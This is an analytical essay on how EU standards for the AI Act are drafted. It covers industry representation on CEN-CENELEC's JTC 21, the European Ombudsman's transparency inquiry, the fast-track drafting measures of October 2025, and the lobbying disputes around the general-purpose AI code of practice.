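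When Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy, the European Commission replied that anyone interested could register with their national body to see the documents. This only partly answers the complaint, because people who gain access can't freely share what they find. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations cooperating in the work. Their code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when using information that isn't in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes that rule without the part about minutes, which makes it sound stricter than it is. But participants may also read it strictly. One participant, from a non-profit, told the group that the rules were so broad that they prevented even discussion of who was on the committee.

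Few mirror committees publish their membership either. The campaign group examined three that do. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, a Euronews article by Kroet, gives the industry shares it found as 56% in France, 50% in the UK (whose national body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC) and 58% in the Netherlands. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

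Some participants say they can see the effect in meetings when a multinational has joined several of these committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled one company's expert defending a comment by a colleague from another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until they turned out to have the same line manager. These are anecdotes selected by the campaign group, but anyone could check whether they were typical if there were a list of employers.

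### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of JTC 21's members, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues had named in posts and a few from conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 fit none of these categories.

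JTC 21's own inclusiveness task group carried out the second count, using a questionnaire launched on 14 March 2025. It asked about the nationality and gender of the committee's experts and the interests they represented. The European Commission summarised the results in February 2026, writing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The summary did not give the number of respondents or the response rate. The full results are on the members' platform.

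Both counts could be accurate if they treat consultants differently. The table divides the campaign group's count of 143 people in two ways. It places the 29 unclassified people outside industry, which may understate industry's share.

| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Counted with companies | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Counted as independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

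If only seven of the consultants described themselves as independent, "everyone else" would have a majority of the 72. Some of them would be right to. A self-employed specialist who attends at her own expense may answer to nobody, but a consultant paid by an AI company clearly answers to that company. The campaign group's sources said that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. The investigation doesn't establish how many of the 24 consultants were paid this way, and consultants on JTC 21 don't have to say publicly who pays them.

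The LinkedIn search also missed people. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts, 57 of them were not in the sample, so companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the committee. Consultants may have been more likely than civil servants to declare their membership online, because advertising a place on the committee can win them clients, whereas a civil servant gains little from it. The campaign group saw no reason to expect such differences between kinds of member. It also couldn't confirm every claim of membership.

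The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because people who care about inclusiveness are probably keener to answer questions about it. Suppose that 110 of 200 experts come from industry. If 40% of them reply and 60% of the other 90 do, the organisers receive 44 forms from industry and 54 from everyone else. People outside industry then appear to hold 55% of the places, although they hold 45%.

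In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, while noting that it had no official figures. It didn't explain the change in its later letter. Membership may have shifted in the meantime, or the Commission may have adopted the questionnaire's categories.

CEN and CENELEC could probably produce a better count easily. If the contact details on JTC 21's platform include work addresses, its managers could count email domains, as Simcoe did for internet standards, and publish only the totals to avoid identifying anyone. That would show how many were company employees, though a consultant's address doesn't reveal her clients. Until then, the evidence suggests that company employees alone made up somewhat less than half, but it doesn't show whether industry as a whole had a majority.

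### Who does the work

The campaign group's main charge is against "Big Tech", but large American firms supplied few of the people it identified. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, the same number as represented civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four each. If these firms dominate JTC 21, it is not because they have the most representatives.

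Staff time may help explain who has influence on the committee. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21's experts for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. A team can follow several drafts at once and keep arguing its position when one member is away. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. With so few writers, it matters less whether industry has 45% or 55% of the names on the list.

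Large firms also supply draft text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit the internal policy it already follows. If the other participants accept that policy as a starting point, the company will spend little to comply with the standard. Existing international standards can have the same effect. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. The campaign group found a named editor for seven of those ISO and IEC standards, and six of the editors represented companies.

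The dispute over one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, is the best test of how far this influence goes. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and a Microsoft employee edited it. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it under the AI Act. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

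The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where they had to. The European Commission separately judged the international standard unsuitable, partly because of how it understood risk. The Commission had told the campaign group that the standard dealt with risk to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. Europe then got its own quality management standard, EN 18286. The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lost, even though the same Microsoft employee was editing the European text, but only after a long delay and with the Commission paying unusually close attention. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, though the investigation contains no direct evidence of this.

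Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present her national committee's agreed position, so she can't vote as she likes. But she can choose when to ask an awkward question and how warmly to support a proposal, and one JTC 21 expert thought the real influence lay in these choices. The campaign group also criticised a plenary held at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied, fairly it seems, that the host country's national body picks the venue and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath.

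### The organisations that the EU pays to attend

The EU's Standardisation Regulation of 2012 requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and social interests such as workers. It doesn't set quotas, so the two bodies could meet this duty by making a serious effort, even if few of these groups take part. For AI, the Commission also requires a report every six months on what the two bodies have done to achieve "appropriate representation and effective participation".

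Four organisations, one for each interest, receive EU money for this work. They are called Annex III organisations after the part of the regulation that sets the criteria for them. The European Commission described their roles and average annual grants in its 2026 reply.

| Organisation | Interest | Average grant a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
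| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and joins several working groups |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all European standardisation, not just AI. If ANEC spent a tenth of its grant on AI, it would have €137,000, enough for perhaps one or two specialists. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told the campaign group that consolidating members' feedback while also taking part in meetings was a full-time job.

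None of the four can vote. SBS still has a strong position because it leads a working group that has produced or is producing some of the main standards under the Act, and the leader judges when members have reached consensus. But the leader is meant to be neutral, so it is easier for SBS to make sure small firms are heard than to argue their case. The inclusiveness group, which SBS and ETUC proposed in 2023, meets monthly and publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) announced a plenary in Copenhagen that November and a report on it in the next issue. Outsiders therefore get a participant's summary instead of the minutes that members receive.

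The four categories date from 2012, when harmonised standards were mostly about product safety, and they fit the AI Act imperfectly. If recruitment software rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, for example, she isn't yet a worker at the company that is hiring or a consumer of the software. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, might speak for her, and 5Rights speaks for children. Equinet, 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit all take part in JTC 21, but none of them is an Annex III organisation. Separately from these categories, the EU offers some individual experts grants through a programme called StandICT.

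In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) recommended widening the categories, giving civil society more of the individual grants and funding a central hub to support newcomers. Most of the experts she interviewed described prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. She interviewed few people, partly because JTC 21's membership is not public, which made them hard to find. Few participants in her workshop for civil society felt confident enough to contribute much, because they knew little about European standards or AI.

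More recent accounts are similar. The non-profit expert who couldn't discuss the membership said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. The Commission maintains that EU funding mostly offsets the Annex III organisations' costs, but it also reports that they count the length and expense of the process among their main difficulties. Both may be true if the grants cover only some meetings and the organisations have to miss the rest.

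### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission answered in late August, after the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025) dates the complaint to 16 July 2025. In its complaint, the group asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

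The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. In her opening letter, she challenged the Commission's statement in its January 2025 response that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. She found this position hard to reconcile with recent case law.

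In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final standards, but it still regarded the drafting as a matter for CEN and CENELEC. It also complained that the quotation had left out its comments about reviewing the standards.

The Commission also repeated its August statement to the campaign group that its digital department did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. The claim about affiliations is believable, because the members' platform doesn't show them. The claim about the minutes is harder to explain, because seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five officials in the AI Office's compliance unit can open the committee's folders, and the Commission had written a year earlier that members could find the minutes there. EU access law applies to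 documents that an institution holds, so there may be a legal difference between holding minutes and reading them on somebody else's platform.

The missing affiliations also weaken the Commission's supervision. The six-monthly participation report shows officials which national body appointed each expert, but they have no independent way to tell how many of the experts work for AI companies.

The Commission had a stronger objection to the campaign group's suggestion of borrowing from the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying them to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a convincing reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could name her employer and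 keep her place. The Commission said only that somebody would need to assess how publishing the membership would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* acknowledges that the Commission had clarified how it monitors JTC 21 and what it had done about inclusiveness. But she thought important issues remained, especially about transparency, and wanted her team to meet officials before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open and how it would handle requests for documents from the drafting process.

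The European Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to act on transparency in the organisations that develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel an EU institution to comply. The Commission has described the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those organisations, so to act it would have to take a broader view of its powers or persuade them to open up voluntarily. It could start with the requests for standards that it sends them, since it already uses these to demand the reports on participation.

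### What the two court rulings decided

The Commission and its critics rely on the same two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier of crushed stone after a building that stood on the stone cracked. A harmonised standard was relevant to whether the stone had been good enough. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. The Court pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including what it called "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

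In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the texts. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

Together the judgments settle the legal position of a finished standard that has been cited in the Official Journal. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman, it relied on the fact that no AI Act standard had yet been cited there. EN 18286 has since been cited, through a decision that Arthur Cox identifies as Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Anyone who asks the Commission for the text of that standard now has a strong claim to see it.

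The European Commission argued that a draft standard has no legal effect and so isn't part of EU law. It concluded that *Public.Resource.Org* can't create an overriding public interest in minutes, drafts and other documents from the drafting stage, and that the Commission must therefore refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission is right that a draft isn't part of EU law, but its conclusion goes further than the judgment. The Court gave one reason for disclosing one kind of document, and there may be other reasons for disclosing the rest. As the European Ombudsman pointed out in April, the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

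The commercial argument is also much stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding the list of drafters' employers. People who can read a nearly final draft may not buy the standard, but nobody would accept the list as a substitute for it. The Commission's earlier objection to publishing the list, that it contains personal data, is more serious, but publishing totals for each type of employer would largely address it.

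The Commission also pointed the Ombudsman to the public enquiry, but outsiders who comment at that stage can't see who wrote the draft or which alternatives the working group rejected. Someone commenting on the recruitment test, for instance, would see the permitted gap in rejection rates without knowing that half the group had wanted a smaller one. The judgments cover the legal status of standards and the public's right to read them, but not who should have been in the working group. A standard from a badly unbalanced committee could therefore comply with them.

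### Can the Commission make up for an unbalanced committee?

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which would leave it without the presumption of conformity. For other laws, the Commission has often relied on outside consultants to assess drafts. One of them, EY, has clients in the industry and people on JTC 21. For AI, the Commission used its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. This review was a serious check, and it gave the experts a chance to make corrections before they had finished.

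The Commission's review is better at catching some faults than others. Suppose JTC 21 lets recruitment software pass if it rejects qualified women up to five percentage points more often than equally qualified men. The Commission's checklist covers whether a standard fits the law, is clear enough to apply consistently, and gives results another tester could reproduce. The five-point limit might do well on all three, but among 1,000 qualified women it would allow up to 50 extra rejections, compared with 20 under a two-point limit. The Commission also intends to check that standards guarantee the level of protection the Act requires, so it could refuse a limit of 30 points. But the Act contains no number that would help it choose between two and five, and the Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

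Refusing a standard can also cause delay. Late standards have already helped to postpone the high-risk duties, and an official who doubted the five-point limit would have to decide whether those doubts justified another long delay.

Officials can avoid some of that by raising objections early, and they have been doing so. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, June 2026) draws on documents, observation and ten interviews to study how the EU controls the bodies it delegates standards to. It concludes that the Commission has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights, and that this might damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Experts may wonder why they should spend years reaching a consensus if officials are going to steer it. The final review also becomes less independent when the reviewers have been advising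 the people drafting the standard. But if the people whose rights are at stake have few representatives on the committee, having an official defend them there may be better than having nobody do it.

Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This helps if a defect is found later, but a trade union or a small firm must first persuade a government or the Parliament to object. The objection has to concern the standard's content, so an unbalanced committee isn't a sufficient ground. The Commission would also be reconsidering a standard it had recently approved, and the objecting government's own national body might have voted for it.

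The most drastic option is for the Commission to write the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can do so when standards are late or inadequate, including when they don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Galvagna recommended this in 2023 to cover rights the committee had neglected. A public institution would then be responsible for the five-point limit, and people could challenge that institution more directly than they can challenge CEN and CENELEC.

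The Commission would still need to know how recruitment software behaves, and the companies that sell it hold much of that knowledge. It would therefore have to consult many of the same people, though it could make the final decision without them. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work in October 2025 by adopting measures that changed who did some of the drafting.

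## Replacing a working group with a small drafting group

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their standards programmes, met on 14–16 October 2025 to deal with JTC 21's delays. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of its most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. They aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

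In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith uses the quality management standard to illustrate the normal route from the enquiry onwards. The table compares that route with the one the boards created.

| Step | Normal route | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group writes the text | The small group finishes the text |
| Before the enquiry | The working group agrees on the draft | The working group receives the draft for information and final comments |
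| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks, and others may comment | No change |
| After a positive result | The drafters revise the text in response to comments | Comments wait for the next version |
| Final approval | National bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text | No vote |

### Who lost what

Working-group experts outside the small drafting group lost the most direct influence. Normally, any of them could propose wording or object to a colleague's, and an unresolved objection made it hard for the group's leader to claim consensus. Under the October measures, they could still read and comment on the draft. The boards didn't say whether anyone had to answer those comments, or whether a working group could stop a draft from going forward.

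National bodies kept their weighted vote at the enquiry but could lose the second vote. Suppose a country with enough votes to block a draft alone objects to only one clause. Normally, it can vote yes at the enquiry, ask for a change, and vote no later if the clause stays the same. If the enquiry vote is the last, it has to accept the clause or block the whole draft. Dropping the second vote to save time could therefore lead to more rejections.

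Liaison organisations such as ANEC and ETUC already had no vote. Smith counts 17 organisations with liaison or partner status in JTC 21. They depend on persuading others, first in the working groups and then through comments at the enquiry, and the measures weakened both channels. Members of the public could still comment through their national body, but with less chance of changing the first edition.

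The European Commission was in a stronger position. In November 2025 its officials confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before its enquiry, which meant the drafters could correct any faults in the first edition. If a trade union found a fault at the enquiry, the correction might have to wait for the second edition.

ISO and IEC also skip the final vote when a draft needs no technical changes. But JTC 21's drafts could apparently skip it even if commenters had shown that changes were necessary.

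This makes combining the two measures riskier than using either alone. Outsiders can catch a small group's mistakes at the enquiry, but that protects users only if somebody then corrects the text. Suppose the group adopts the five-point limit from the recruitment example, and commenters persuade everyone that two points would be right. The first edition would still have the five-point limit, though the Commission could refuse to cite it.

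### The case for fewer drafters

Three weeks before the boards met, Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, had given EU governments three reasons for the delays in its slides: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). At the committee's November plenary, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise and supported the boards' decision.

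The December issue of ETUC's newsletter reports that the group writing the risk management standard was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. If each took ten minutes, the group would need about 67 hours, or 33 weekly two-hour meetings. A few experienced drafters could get through such a list much faster, especially if they didn't have to explain each decision to newcomers.

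But the small group added no expertise, because its members were already working on the standards. It also could not remove every cause of delay. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed a series of improvements before it could support the Act, so the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. A smaller group would also have had to do this rewrite, though it might have finished faster.

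CEN and CENELEC were also trying to speed up the work without taking away anyone's seat. They had shortened administrative steps and assigned more resources. On 30 September, the boards postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The calendar presented in November set strict time limits for resolving comments. Because these changes overlapped, any later gain in speed is hard to attribute to the small group.

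### The project leaders' protest

On 23 October 2025 the leaders of several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to "handpicked experts" finishing the drafts, which they thought broke the two bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, adds that some drafters expected the faster process to seriously harm standardisation.

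These people were in charge of writing the standards, so they stood to lose some control over their own projects, but they were also well placed to know why the drafts were late. Their complaint about the rules is harder to judge. CMS understood CEN and CENELEC to be relying on existing rules that allow a shorter procedure, but a rule that allows them to skip a vote doesn't necessarily allow a board to take the final drafting away from a working group.

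CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, but they didn't claim that those organisations had agreed. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) summarised the reply as defending a departure from consensus, though the two bodies said consensus remained central to their work. The enquiry still required broad support among countries, but before that stage the small group no longer clearly needed its colleagues' agreement.

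### Who joined the group

The boards' only stated criterion for membership was that the experts already be active. They didn't say who would choose the experts, how many there would be, or whether the group needed a balance of interests. Neither the boards' statement nor ETUC's newsletters name a member or an employer. This group shows why the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency, since an outsider would want to know whether most of the people finishing a draft worked for companies that sell the systems it covers.

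Choosing active experts also favours organisations that already had the resources to take part. A consumer group's only specialist, who divides her time between several drafts, might not qualify as active.

The plan did change in some way after the protest. ETUC reported in November that JTC 21's chair had worked with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. It didn't describe the changes, but it referred to small drafting "groups", while the boards' statement describes a single group. One group finishing all six drafts would give a few people a great deal of influence, while separate groups, each including the project leader, would be much closer to the editing teams that committees usually use.

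### What happened to the six drafts

The boards' statement doesn't name the six drafts. CMS reported that they concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and JTC 21 had four drafts on those subjects at the time. The table follows these four, and it is unclear what the other two were. The July 2026 information comes from Portail Qualité's data sheet, which lists only the committee's major standards.

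| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | In development as three separate standards |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Not listed |
| Bias | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development |
| Datasets | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development |

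The first draft may have been split into three after comments at the enquiry, or the committee may have reorganised the work before holding one. Neither the July sheet nor ETUC's newsletters give an enquiry result for any of the four. The datasets project was still seeking more contributions in December 2025, which suggests a closed group hadn't taken over all of its writing.

None of the six drafts had become a harmonised standard a year after the boards' decision. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, with the rest still in development. The last quarter of 2026 had just begun, so there was still a little time to meet the boards' target. The drafts might have taken even longer without the small group, but there is no sign yet of the speed that was supposed to justify it.

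### The standard that kept its working group

EN 18286 is a useful comparison because its own working group finished it. The committee approved the project in October 2024, and the working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting. The enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January.

The boards' measures would have let this standard skip its formal vote too, but it probably didn't. iTeh's standards catalogue lists a formal approval vote on it as closed on 11 June 2026. The text also changed after the enquiry, whereas under the exceptional rule, changes that commenters asked for would have waited for the next edition. The final scope leaves out the "improvement" of a quality management system, which the draft's scope covered, and the final version adds that the standard is mainly for organisations supplying high-risk systems.

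Revising the draft and holding the vote took 20 weeks, from 22 January to 11 June. Skipping both steps could save roughly that much time on a standard.

The normal route was still faster than planned. When the enquiry opened, CEN's earlier catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2025), listed a publication date of 31 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC announced publication about six months before then, on 30 July 2026, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The project had taken 21 months from approval, not counting the earlier argument over whether to adopt the international standard instead.

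The quality management group's success shows that an open working group in this committee could reach agreement, answer comments and publish early. It doesn't prove that the other groups could have done the same. Quality management has established models to borrow from, such as ISO 9001, while a group writing about bias has to settle questions that earlier product standards rarely faced.

### Urgency after the postponement

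As of October 2025, the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Even if the boards' plan worked perfectly, the delayed standards would arrive at least two months later. The measures could shorten the time companies had duties without standards to follow, but they couldn't prevent it.

On 19 November, a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed to postpone those duties until the standards and other support were ready. Six days earlier, CMS had seen no firm sign of a broad delay, so it would be unfair to fault the boards for not planning for one. The final law instead set fixed dates, with the first duties starting on 2 December 2027.

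The extra 16 months weaken the case for skipping comments and votes, but companies also need time to apply a standard before the duties begin. EN 18286, for example, took 18 weeks to go from the end of its formal vote to legal effect. The table shows the latest date an enquiry could open, assuming 12 weeks for the enquiry, 20 weeks for comments and the vote, and the same 18 weeks after the vote.

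| Time companies need before 2 December 2027 | Latest start with comments and a vote | Latest start without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-December 2026 | Early May 2027 |
| 6 months | Mid-June 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| 12 months | Mid-December 2025 | Early May 2026 |

If they kept to their planned enquiry dates, the two trustworthiness drafts could have gone through the normal process and still left companies at least six months. The bias and datasets drafts were further behind, so skipping those steps might make a real difference to them. But mistakes in these two drafts could also affect people such as job applicants more directly than mistakes in the others, and companies would benefit less from early publication if a corrected edition soon made them change their systems again. A small group could still speed up the writing of these two drafts, but the boards would have a stronger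 case for spending the 20 weeks on comments and a vote.

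## How the EU code for general-purpose models was drafted

Thirteen experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, another document for the AI Act, in a little over nine months. They finished three months before CEN and CENELEC turned to a small drafting group. About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but the companies that make the models also had separate meetings with the drafters.

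### Why the AI Act uses a code

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, before there were harmonised standards for these models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a way to bridge the gap. In July 2025, the site gave August 2027 or later as the expected date for the standards.

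Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they meet the duties by following the code, while other providers have to show it another way. The code doesn't give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Providers can sign only some of its chapters, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they then can't use the code to show compliance in the areas covered by the chapters they leave out.

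The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers the testing of models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the chapter applies to only a few companies.

Those companies had a reason to take part in the drafting. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) explained that the Commission could impose common rules if the AI Office, its department supervising these models, found the code inadequate. A company that disliked the code therefore couldn't count on avoiding rules if the drafting failed.

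### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the call on 30 July 2024, and every eligible applicant could join the code's plenary. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants included model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society, copyright holders and academics. EU governments took part through the AI Board, where each has a representative, and public bodies from elsewhere in the world could observe.

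The plenary divided into four working groups, and the AI Office chose their chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had volunteered. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, among the selection criteria. The Office also wanted a mix of countries and genders.

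These thirteen people drafted the code. The about 1,000 participants in its working groups could speak at meetings and comment in writing, but the published procedure gave them no vote on the text and, unlike the normal procedure in JTC 21, didn't require their consensus.

There were three rounds of written comments. The European Commission (2024) published the deadline for each round with that round's draft.

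| Draft | Published | Comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |

The longest comment period included Christmas and New Year. After the third round closed, the drafters took another 102 days to finish the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The March timetable included working-group meetings, provider workshops and a closing plenary, but no fourth round of written comments, so participants had no scheduled opportunity to object in writing to late changes.

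A thousand participants also left little time for each person to speak. If they had split evenly between the four groups and all attended a two-hour meeting, each would have had less than 30 seconds. Twenty companies in a workshop of the same length would have had six minutes each.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. A small charity could become a participant far more easily than it could join a JTC 21 working group, but it might still need more than 14 days to find someone who could judge a clause on model evaluation.

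### The provider workshops

The first workshop for model providers took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* names that workshop and a written public consultation as the basis for the draft. More than 430 organisations and individuals had answered the consultation, so other groups had also contributed by then, but only the providers had their own workshop. According to the timetable, the providers had had four workshops by the end of March 2025.

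Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign on lobbying, published an investigation in April 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the groups had found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, attended the provider workshops. The groups said that other participants, in their separate workshops, had mostly just upvoted questions and comments on Slido, an online polling tool.

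Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that everyone involved had been equally able to contribute through "the same channels". His statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account that providers attended dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

On the same page, the Commission gave the better defence that providers are the code's "main addressees". Providers would have to run the tests, and they knew things about their models that the thirteen drafters needed to know. This justifies meeting them separately, but it doesn't explain why hospitals or third-party evaluators shouldn't have had their own meeting. When the third draft came out, the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream companies to further discussions, but the providers had already held three workshops.

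The charge came up again near the end of the drafting. In an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in this final period. Other participants had no further round of written comments at that stage.

The campaign groups also objected to the AI Office's contractors. The Office had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. The groups argued that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The groups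 complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. The thirteen drafters' independence would be a weaker safeguard if the people summarising a thousand comments for them had clients with a stake in the result, although neither consultancy's ties show that a consultant altered a clause.

Companies complained too. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying document from the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by members of civil society. The Commission called the same thirteen leaders independent experts. Most of them were academics or worked for research organisations, which a company may reasonably see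 as closer to civil society than to industry.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* found both sides still unhappy in July. Industry groups largely thought the code was too restrictive, and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. These complaints are poor evidence that the drafters struck the right balance, because each side has a reason to complain whatever the text says.

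### Two provisions through the drafts

The code's text is a better test of influence, and one provision to trace through the drafts is the one on who evaluates a model. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and lets them use either internal or external testing. The first draft of the code went further, calling for independent experts to test such models before release. The third draft required a provider to get an independent external assessment before putting the model on the market, unless it could show that the model was safe enough not to need one.

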